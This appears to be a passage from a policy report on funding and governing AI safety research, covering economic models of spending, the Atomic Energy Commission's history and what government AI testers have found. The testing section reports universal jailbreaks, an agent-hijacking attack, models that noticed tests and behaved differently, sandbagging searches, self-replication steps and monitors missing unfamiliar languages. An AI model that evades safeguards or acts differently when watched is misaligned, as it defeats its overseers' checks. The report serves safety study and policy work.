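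The newest proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), would legally require American companies to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and 70% on outside customers, leaving only 5% for making their models more capable. The project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start automating AI research soon, mainly intends the rule to slow companies down. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how much safety research is worth funding in a country whose companies are still developing AI at full speed.

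### What is it worth to avoid the risk?

A share of the AI budget is a sensible target only if the budget is about the right size. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) started instead from what people will pay to stay alive.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Americans have already made a large sacrifice in response to a smaller risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

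Spending can't remove the whole risk, so Jones multiplies three numbers:

- **Effectiveness, 0.01.** Spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level.
- **Risk, 1%.** This is the chance that AI kills everyone over the next two decades.
- **Value of life, 180.** A $10 million life is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year ($56,000).

The result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8% of national income. In dollars it is 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. The effectiveness figure is modest, since doubling spending would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.993%.

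Jones also built a fuller model. It assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend was 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different inputs, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

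The yearly percentages look much too high on the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare ten years of benefits with one year of costs. The simple calculation has the same problem if the 1.8% is spent every year. That calculation makes more sense as a total of $1,000 per person, or $100 a year for ten years.

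That is still far more than governments spend now. At $100 each, 340 million Americans would pay $34 billion a year, about 600 times NIST's minimum. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the total would be $3.4 billion, about 60 times that minimum. So Jones's main conclusion, that society spends too little on prevention, holds even after a large correction to the numbers.

The case for spending more might not hold if prevention research is much less effective than Jones assumes. If the risk were 0.1% and money worked 100 times less well, the right amount would be $34 million, which is less than NIST already spends. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of prevention research lowers the risk. Jones chose an effectiveness value of 0.01 because it seemed plausible.

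The calculation counts only people alive today, and giving any weight to future generations would justify spending more. It also treats society as a single spender. The benefits of prevention research cross borders, so a small country that counted only its own citizens' lives would spend far too little.

### Gan's model of a company's compute

Jones's method gives an amount, but not when to spend it or what to give up for it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined both questions for a single AI company.

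The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of the company's programming and ends when AI beats the top human experts at virtually every mental task. The company's compute doubles every six months. At what Gan calls full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

The pace of progress depends on compute and on how good the current model is at AI research:

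pace = research skill of the current model × √(compute used for capability research)

Research skill rises tenfold over the period, so progress speeds up. The pace of progress scales with the square root of compute, so extra compute helps less and less. If the company halves the share of compute that goes to capability research, the pace falls by only 29%. The takeoff then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute stayed constant, but a company that slows down has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

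Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), distinguishes two forms of danger. State hazard comes from the models already running and grows with every month of use. Step hazard comes from building a more capable model without knowing how it will behave, and it grows with every gain in capability. Slowing down leaves the step hazard unchanged, because the company still makes the same gains in capability, but it adds state hazard, because the company runs each dangerous model for longer. A slowdown therefore helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time.

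What they learn goes into a stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−knowledge)

If 5% of compute goes to safety, the company learns enough in eight months to halve all later danger. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff can study models that are already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Tripling that share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 37%.

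The last step is to add up the monthly danger and convert the total into a probability of catastrophe. A danger of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. At full speed the total is 1.39, which gives 75%.

Gan then looked for better ways to divide the compute. In the table below, all the extra compute for safety is taken from what would have served customers, so capability research goes as fast as before. Under each alternative, customers lose the same 11.5% of the service they would have had during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

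| Compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% after the first 30% of the gain in capability | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the best plan of this kind lowers it to 14%.

Spending early accounts for seven of the 24 percentage points. Knowledge the company gains in the first months protects it against nearly all the danger to come. Customers also lose less from cuts made early, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

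If society is willing to sacrifice six times as much in services, the best plan also slows capability research early on, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 21%. Gan thinks Anthropic should already take its extra safety compute from capability research. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, so it can spare more from capability research.

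### How much of this comes from the assumptions?

The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also used the project's guess that a strict safety regime might reduce the risk to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and can't be evidence for it. It shows what follows if the assumption is true.

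The results are far worse under more pessimistic assumptions. In one test, safety research was much less productive, its lessons carried over poorly to stronger models, and some of it sped up capability research. Nearly tripling the compute for safety then reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 98.6% to 98.1%. In another test, the danger continued after the takeoff instead of ending with it, and the chance of catastrophe stayed above 99%. Gan presents all of these numbers as scenario outputs, not forecasts.

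A national programme shouldn't adopt these percentages either. Governments don't usually run frontier companies, and a 50, 5 and 45 percent split would not suit a university supercomputer. The regulator in the model can also see what every chip is doing and enforce the plan, which no government can do today.

The argument about timing does carry over, because it depends mainly on knowledge accumulating. But national programmes tend to announce a plan, spend several years building, and reach full capacity only at the end, as Britain will with the supercomputer due in 2030. If the most dangerous models arrive before that capacity does, safety researchers will have missed the months when their work was most valuable. A government that took this risk seriously would rent computing time for them now, even at a higher price.

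In the model, the company's knowledge protects only the company, but publicly funded researchers can publish a method that every developer can use. The benefit of public research could therefore be much larger, though it would be zero if developers ignored the method.

The model also gives a reason not to slow capability research without funding safety research. When Gan reduced the productivity of safety research to less than about a sixth of the baseline, a slowdown by itself added more danger than it removed, because people spent longer with dangerous models and learned little from it.

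### Could the field use more money?

Sceptics of bigger budgets say there are too few good safety researchers and ideas, so extra money would go to weak projects or just raise salaries. They are partly right. ARIA stopped its £18 million competition for Safeguarded AI partly because it thought there would probably be no winner. Researchers take years to train, and AI companies can outbid any ministry for the best ones.

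There is little evidence of untapped talent. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows that many people want to work in the area, but the fellowship was in public policy, and applying for one is much easier than doing technical research on deceptive models. A better measure would be the number of proposals that reviewers rated as good but funders couldn't support, which every funder has and could publish.

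Britain's institute roughly tripled its technical staff in two and a half years, or about 60% a year, and apparently kept its standards high. If that is roughly as fast as a programme can grow well, an American one would need about six years to expand 17-fold, as the one-third target requires. A government that tried to reach a third in one budget would probably waste a lot of money, but that doesn't justify staying at 2%.

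Some kinds of prevention can also grow faster than the number of researchers. A university team that can afford to train one model could run a much more convincing experiment with enough compute to train ten, without needing more researchers. Screening DNA orders and repairing software in water systems mostly require ordinary engineers, and there are many more of them than researchers.

Gan's model already reflects a version of the sceptics' point. Tripling the compute for safety speeds up learning by only 37%, yet the extra compute is still worth it in the baseline. When Gan weakened the returns further, so that nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, taking the compute from capability research became better than taking it from customers, because that gave the rest of the learning more time. If money really can't speed up safety research, that is an argument for slowing model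 development, and sceptics who use it to defend the current budget have to explain why development should stay on schedule.

### Relabelling capability work

Any target gives people a reason to rename what they already do. The American AI budget would make this easy because one of its headings covers both basic abilities, such as planning and reasoning, and efforts to make AI "more efficient and robust". An official who had to show that a third of the money went to safety could reclassify most of the robustness projects as safety and change nothing else.

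Companies' figures are no easier to check. Anthropic's 6% comes from staff labelling a week's work as best they could. The company told investors that it manages compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so an auditor would have no separate accounts for safety work to inspect. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead used an AI model to sort companies' publications by title into safety, capability and other work. This method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it relies on titles the companies choose, and it counts a blog post the same as a project that took a year.

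The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could ever reliably tell safety research from capability research. It instead proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from all their safety compute, apart from a few approved exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. However, companies might keep their real production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use.

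Publication removes the reward for cheating, but it doesn't prevent unintended spillover. If a safety project happens to reveal a better way to train models, publishing it makes the method available to everyone. In its forecast, the AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5% directly on capability. In Gan's tests, finding out whether safety work had this side effect was worth much more than finding out whether safety research was weak. This strengthens the case for making a spillover check a condition of every large grant.

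The project would start the minimum at 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies waste all of it on capability, and raise it towards 25% only once the published work looks like real safety progress. National programmes could do the same. For the United States, 5% of the 2026 request would be $140 million, about two and a half times NIST's minimum and well within what the field could use. Congress could then increase it by about 60% a year as long as reviewers were still rejecting good proposals.

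## Should the body that promotes AI also study its dangers?

A government that funds prevention research must also decide who will spend the money. The obvious candidate is the body that runs the national AI programme, because it already has the budget, computers and industry contacts, but it also has the most to lose if the research finds dangers.

### The case for combining

Taken to its end, the argument for putting both jobs in one place has the state building advanced AI itself:

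1. Safety research needs the most capable models.
2. Only organisations that build or host those models have full access to them.
3. So a state that wants to do the research has to take part in building them.

Research on loss of control needs the newest models, as do dangerous-capability evaluations. Researchers can't learn how a model behaves when it recognises a test by studying an older model that doesn't recognise it. The rest of the agenda needs the newest models much less, and some work, such as DNA screening, doesn't require a frontier model.

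Only the companies now have full access to their best models, including versions they use internally, but this depends on contracts and laws, which a government can change without building anything. It can also offer companies something in return. Goertzel reports in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that OpenAI has called for a stronger government safety body that would use classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may need government help to stop hostile states from stealing their models. A state could provide that protection, or host a copy of a model on its own machines, in exchange for access.

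The argument leaves out the risk that building AI will intensify competition. A state project that works alongside existing companies adds a competitor, leaving all of them less time for safety. One that replaces those companies ends the race at home but may worsen the race with other countries. Barnett and Scher oppose such a project because they think China might race harder or threaten sabotage. They also see an advantage in it, since a government that later wanted to halt AI would have fewer developers to stop.

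*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the case where a single project replaces competing ones and concludes that the effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all the chips would speed up the American work, and a bigger lead would leave more time to pause late in development. But China might pool its chips too, and a government that had sold the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. Competition between companies also does some good, because rivals examine one another's models and publish safety work to look responsible. Forethought tentatively judged that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but called the question very uncertain. That uncertainty seems right, since there is no data on any of these effects.

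A better, more modest argument for combining the two roles is that people who build a system know where it is likely to fail and can fix what they find. That is a good reason for every builder to employ safety researchers, but it doesn't mean that only builders should.

### Why a promoter might look away

Ministers use investment, jobs and adoption to judge the officials who promote AI. A finding that a new model is dangerous could reduce all three, so these officials have reasons to doubt the finding, delay it or fund something else. Even honest people tend to find incomplete evidence good enough when they need a programme to succeed.

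Promoters have a reason to prevent accidents, since an accident would ruin them too. But an accident might never happen, or might happen years later when somebody else is in charge, while they would feel the effects of a delay this year.

A separate body would have its own bias, since an institute whose budget depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to keep finding danger. Exaggerating the danger can waste money and hold back useful products, but it is easier to correct than withholding results, because critics can only challenge results that have been published.

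### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States had a combined body of this kind for 20 years. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of making nuclear weapons, encouraging private nuclear power, and protecting the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) credits the AEC with conscientious work and cautious engineering assumptions, even though Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the regulation and so had some reason to be hard on the AEC. The hurry to develop nuclear power came largely from fear of other countries, and one commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

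In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a breeder reactor, an advanced design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's committee of outside safety experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and in August it voted three to one for the permit. One commissioner in the majority explained that waiting for better assurance "might delay a very important program". The decision was less reckless than it sounds, because the permit required the companies to settle the safety questions before running the reactor.

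Two later episodes resemble a national AI programme more closely because they concern research. By the late 1960s, reactors were so large that a melting core might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on emergency cooling. The AEC was building a test reactor to study accidents in which the cooling water escaped. The project fell far behind schedule, partly because it was poorly managed, and the AEC moved money from this and other safety research to breeder reactors, although its own safety staff objected.

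Then emergency cooling failed in some preliminary tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The tests suggested that emergency cooling might fail in a real reactor but did not prove it, because a real core was 12 feet long and the model differed in other ways. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme.

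The news got out, and the AEC had to hold hearings on emergency cooling that took 135 days. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry in October 1971 that the AEC would now act mainly as a referee, but many people had stopped believing the agency. After a debate between a critic and a radiation expert from a national laboratory, one student said of the expert, "we can't believe him. He works for the government." Walker attributes much of this distrust to the Vietnam War. But the AEC's record had also given people little reason to believe its reassurances, even the correct ones, and such distrust harms the promoters themselves.

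By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) published history. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created the NRC. The NRC's five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The Act names only three grounds for the president to remove them: inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The job of promoting nuclear power went to a new energy research agency. In 1977 that agency became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*), which now runs the Genesis Mission.

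The most useful detail for AI is that the promoter kept some of the safety research but no longer had the final say on safety. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, wanted the energy agency to have a major research effort on the safety of new energy sources. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office and had it license some of the energy agency's demonstration reactors. Other agencies had to do research for the NRC on request and, under a provision now in the U.S. Code, give it "information and physical access" to their facilities.

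### Where the comparison fails

The AEC granted permits, which neither CAISI (the US testing centre) nor Britain's AI Security Institute can do. The Detroit reactor is therefore less relevant to AI than the cooling research, because a testing body that cannot approve anything can still suppress a result or lose its funding to more exciting work.

The government had started with a monopoly on nuclear power technology and still owned the laboratories, so Congress could help the NRC by giving orders to other agencies. The same orders today would give an AI body access to the national laboratories but not to OpenAI. A separate AI body needs a legal right of access to the companies to find out what they are doing.

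Nuclear engineers also agreed on what an emergency cooling system had to do, even when they argued about whether it would work. AI researchers have no accepted test of whether a model is aligned, so a separate body would have to invent many of its methods. Fewer people can do that than can check a design against a standard. Even in the 1950s, when congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after the Detroit permit, they advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to find qualified people for purely regulatory work.

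The split was presumably also meant to get nuclear plants approved faster, since Nixon asked for a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis that followed the Arab oil embargo. A government that wants quick approvals for AI could have the same reason to set up a separate body.

### Have the new safety bodies stayed independent?

The American evidence is poor. In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also been acting director.

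By November the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had stopped publishing its research. Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

Critics quoted in the article feared that officials might alter or tone down the findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, because its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The two officials were anonymous, and the article reports no case of anyone changing a finding. But the silence is still harmful, because outsiders can't tell whether the results were reassuring or were withheld.

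The reported pressure came from the White House, not the Commerce Department, so moving the centre to a different ministry would have done little to protect it. The centre lacked a law setting out its job, its director's term and its duty to publish.

Britain's record is better, although its institute also sits inside a department that promotes AI. The directors' letter to the prime minister in November 2026 shows that a unit inside government can deliver bad news. But the prime minister was about to seek an international agreement on AI, so the news was useful to him. Reporting a finding that threatened a large investment that ministers had just announced would be a much harder test.

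### Four ways to organise the research

A government can put the research in a unit of the ministry that promotes AI, set up an independent institute by law, give grants to universities, or run a single national project that builds AI and studies its dangers.

| Arrangement | Access to the best models | Independence | Pay | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the promoting ministry | By agreement with companies | Weak | Below the companies | A minister can close it or change its job |
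| Independent institute | Good, if the law compels companies | Strong | Below the companies, but the law can set its own scale | Closing it takes a new law |
| University grants | Mostly open-weight models | Strong, unless companies pay too | Lowest | Existing grants usually run on, new ones may stop |
| Single state project | Complete | Weak without an outside board | Could come closest to the companies | Hard to stop, even when it should stop |

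The ministry unit's great advantage is speed. Britain's unit was hiring researchers within months, while a law creating an independent institute could easily have taken years. A government could reasonably start with a unit, then pass a law while its founders are still in office, giving it fixed terms and a mixed board like the NRC's. Those protections work only as long as presidents and courts respect them, but they at least make interference public.

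University grants help protect research on AI's dangers from politics. Professors keep their jobs when a ministry loses interest, and a minister would have trouble silencing researchers at 30 universities. But grants can't replace an institute, because few companies will give dozens of universities their unreleased models and no government will give them its secrets.

Pay is the hardest problem, because no public body can match a company that gives its staff valuable shares. An institute can instead offer access to secret information, influence over policy and the freedom to publish. If it stops publishing, as CAISI did, it also loses one of the best reasons to work there.

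The builders should study the dangers, as they did after 1974, and a separate body should be able to check their work and publish its findings. A national programme that can afford only one of these should fund the separate body, because the companies already have a reason to do some of the research themselves.

### Could a single state project be made safe?

Hastings-Woodhouse considered how to reduce the dangers of a project in which the US government takes direct control of building artificial general intelligence. The study draws on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but follows up freely, with experts in AI safety and governance. It doesn't give their number, their names or the questions. Its seven safety features are therefore best read as one researcher's proposals, many of them borrowed from other risky work such as nuclear power and aviation:

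1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff who disagree with a decision can have someone argue their case anonymously.
2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once, but a longer halt needs approval from more senior people.
3. A board of civilian experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether the project may train a larger model or start using a new one internally.
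4. One team audits the safety work. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and has no part in managing the risk.
5. An intelligence division tracks China's progress and plans for crises. It is separate from the builders, who might exaggerate the race to justify going faster.
6. A national laboratory develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. The board approves limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research. A 30-fold speed-up might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

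If the AEC had been set up with these seven features, the board would probably have stopped the Detroit permit, because the experts' doubts would have been binding. The reporting rules and the auditors would have made it harder to withhold the cooling test results. But none of the features reserves money or compute for safety research, so the project could still cut that research to fund faster development, as the AEC did.

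The board's veto depends on "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The builders would have to present one before each major step. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that following the rules would in effect delay the project until somebody can. A government that had started the project to beat China would then be under enormous pressure to drop the rules. The president could nominate more agreeable board members, or Congress could remove the veto.

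Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power. The seven features don't adequately address this, and Hastings-Woodhouse largely excludes the concentration of power from the study, apart from a plan for a coup by people within the project. The features would make a careless project much safer, but would do little to restrain a government determined to go ahead. Several could be adopted without the project. A national laboratory could start work on verification now, and any existing AI institute could give its staff a protected way to object.

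## What has the research achieved so far, at home and across borders?

Governments have been testing advanced AI models since late 2023. The research behind those tests could succeed in several ways. Testers might find a dangerous flaw that the developer fixes before release. Developers might adopt a publicly funded method, or a company or minister might change a decision because of a finding. The best result would be a measurable reduction in a risk.

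The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the research works. Suppose the chance of one was 1% a year without the research and 0.5% with it. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time if the research did nothing, and 98.5% of the time if it worked. Someone who started out 50% sure that the research worked should be only 50.4% sure after three such years.

Bad preparation can also go unnoticed in years without a disaster. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a flu pandemic topped Britain's official risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations failed against Covid-19 because planners had not expected people without symptoms to spread the disease.

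### What the British testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public record of government testing. It covers more than 30 systems, the newest from October 2025. Before the report, the institute had mostly shared its results with companies and other parts of government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

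The testers gave models two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, and compared the answers with those of people with PhDs. They also gave models software and hacking tasks to do without help, usually ten times each. The best models improved quickly:

| Task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
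| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score (2022) | 60% above it |

The best models got about 60% of the biology questions right, compared with 38% for the experts. A trial with people is better evidence of danger than a quiz. In one such trial, people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, a way of producing live virus in a laboratory. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9, but even the low end is a large effect.

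The institute also looked beyond written protocols and found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be partly because more determined people asked more questions.

The results on loss of control were less alarming. Models were fairly good at the early steps of self-replication, such as getting money and computing power, but poor at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there. The testers also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They found no case of a model doing this unprompted, though in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on models' written output, so it could have missed sandbagging that didn't show up in their written reasoning.

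Some of these findings soon became outdated. In 2025, models could often complete the easiest of the first three stages of an attack on a simulated network, but rarely the other two. By August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3 had overstepped the limits of the institute's tests. The institute had warned that it might be underestimating what models could do. Two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around one model had raised its hacking score by nearly ten percentage points.

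### Have safeguards become stronger?

The institute also tried to break companies' safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested.

These attacks became harder in some cases. With one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick that got it to answer questions about biological misuse. With another model, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Of the published results, this comes closest to a measured fall in a risk.

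This comparison covers only two models, in the area that companies defend best. Basic jailbreaks worked on other recent models. Needing seven hours to find an attack would stop many casual users but not a patient group with an expert. Once someone publishes the attack, others may be able to repeat it in minutes until the company fixes the flaw.

It is also hard to divide the credit between the companies and the institute. The improvement followed new safety training at OpenAI, new filters at Anthropic and faster repairs. The companies developed those methods, and the institute helped by finding weaknesses in them. Nobody knows how strong the safeguards would have been without government testers.

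As in the earlier benchmark studies, more capable models did not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public hacking competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. How strong the safeguards were depended mostly on how much work developers had put into them.

### When testing changed a product

In a few documented cases, developers have fixed flaws that government testers found. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the American testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards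 against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes.

In the same month, Anthropic said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led it to restructure part of its safeguards. These are achievements, but CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after release, and all these accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise a warning they ignored. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the institute helps companies fix vulnerabilities before AI systems are widely used, but gives no example.

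Other findings had much less effect. According to the House of Lords debate in June 2026, Anthropic released a model although the institute had found ways past its safeguards. CAISI published DeepSeek's poor test results, but no developer can recall or repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Government testing works best with companies that want to cooperate, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

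There is somewhat better evidence that testing changes government decisions. Britain's prime minister cited the institute's warning when he announced a cabinet committee on AI. There is less evidence that developers have adopted publicly funded methods, partly because large programmes such as the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI are young. DARPA's cyber challenge has made the most progress, since its systems have already found real flaws in widely used software.

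### Why countries leave the work to one another

Bostrom called reducing existential risk a public good. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay for the research. Suppose a way to detect deceptive models would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of ten countries. It would be worth $300 million in total, but a country that paid for it alone would lose $70 million. Each country would prefer to wait for another to pay, which economists call free riding, and the method might never be developed.

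A large country might benefit enough from the method to pay for it alone. If it were worth $150 million to the United States, the US government could fund it, and the other nine countries would benefit for free. But the United States would stop spending once another dollar brought Americans less than a dollar in benefits, even if it still brought the world much more. So a single funder can pay for the most valuable research and still leave a lot of worthwhile work undone. The obvious remedy is for countries to share the cost, as Canada does by contributing to Britain's Alignment Project.

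Safety knowledge is also unlike most public goods because some of it is dangerous to share. A published jailbreak helps attackers as well as developers. Published test questions can get into a model's training data, which makes the model's score on that test unreliable. But foreign governments and university researchers can't check or use findings that aren't shared with them.

The Canadian AI safety institute has suggested a compromise, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers would publish what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold jailbreak details and the questions about weapons and hacking. The proposal is sensible, though it does not cover whether testers should name the models.

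The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name any companies, so neither a hospital choosing an AI system nor another government can learn from it which ones have weak safeguards.

### Ten members, one test

The main attempt to share this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

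Members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether they could compare results. In the first test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the scores. So if two governments report different results for the same model, the settings they used may explain the difference.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a later exercise on safety in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. AI judges and human reviewers also disagreed about some answers, so automatic scores could be wrong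 in languages that the AI judge handled badly.

Most of the prompts covered subjects such as privacy and copyright, which have little to do with catastrophe. The weakness still matters for prevention, because an attacker can exploit it by translating a request. The British institute has warned that a strong model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Another joint exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks and hacking, and again focused on methods rather than how dangerous the agents were.

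In February 2026 the members set out what they agreed on, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There were eight points:

1. Decide what a test is for before designing it.
2. Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
3. Choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly.
4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
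5. Report each test separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
7. Give the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use.
8. Consider other languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, and it is slightly worrying that ten governments needed to write it down. The questions members had not settled are more revealing: whether a test needs a "risk model" (an account of how what it measures could lead to harm, which a funder of prevention research would ask for first), how much to publish, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

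The statement creates no obligations. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, called the consensus preliminary and said CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July with more detailed guidance. It covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make results comparable, ways to bring out a model's full ability, and common technical faults. It is meant for outside evaluators, including the kind of auditors that six American companies have promised to hire by the end of 2026, so it may be more useful than it sounds. But it covers only automatic scoring of language models, and the members have not yet agreed on guidance for agents, the systems that caused the incidents of 2026.

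Countries share even less about accidents. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such reports would provide safety data that takes unusually little effort to collect, because the events have already happened.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries among the founders.

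There were 38 founding members by November, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to start full operations, so it is too early to judge it by results.

Its stated functions have little to do with prevention research. The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists them as common technical standards, making AI products work together, and supporting open-source software. The objectives include promoting safe AI and wider access to the technology. Common standards could include tests for dangerous capabilities, but so far nobody has announced any such test.

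Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the organisation as a step towards making AI itself "an international public good that benefits all" in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This differs from Bostrom's claim. Sharing a safety method makes everyone safer, but sharing a powerful model also gives it to people who will misuse it. Still, the organisation gives many poorer countries their only seat in these discussions, and they will need to know how to test the AI they import. It could do a lot of good by teaching them how to do this.

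### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

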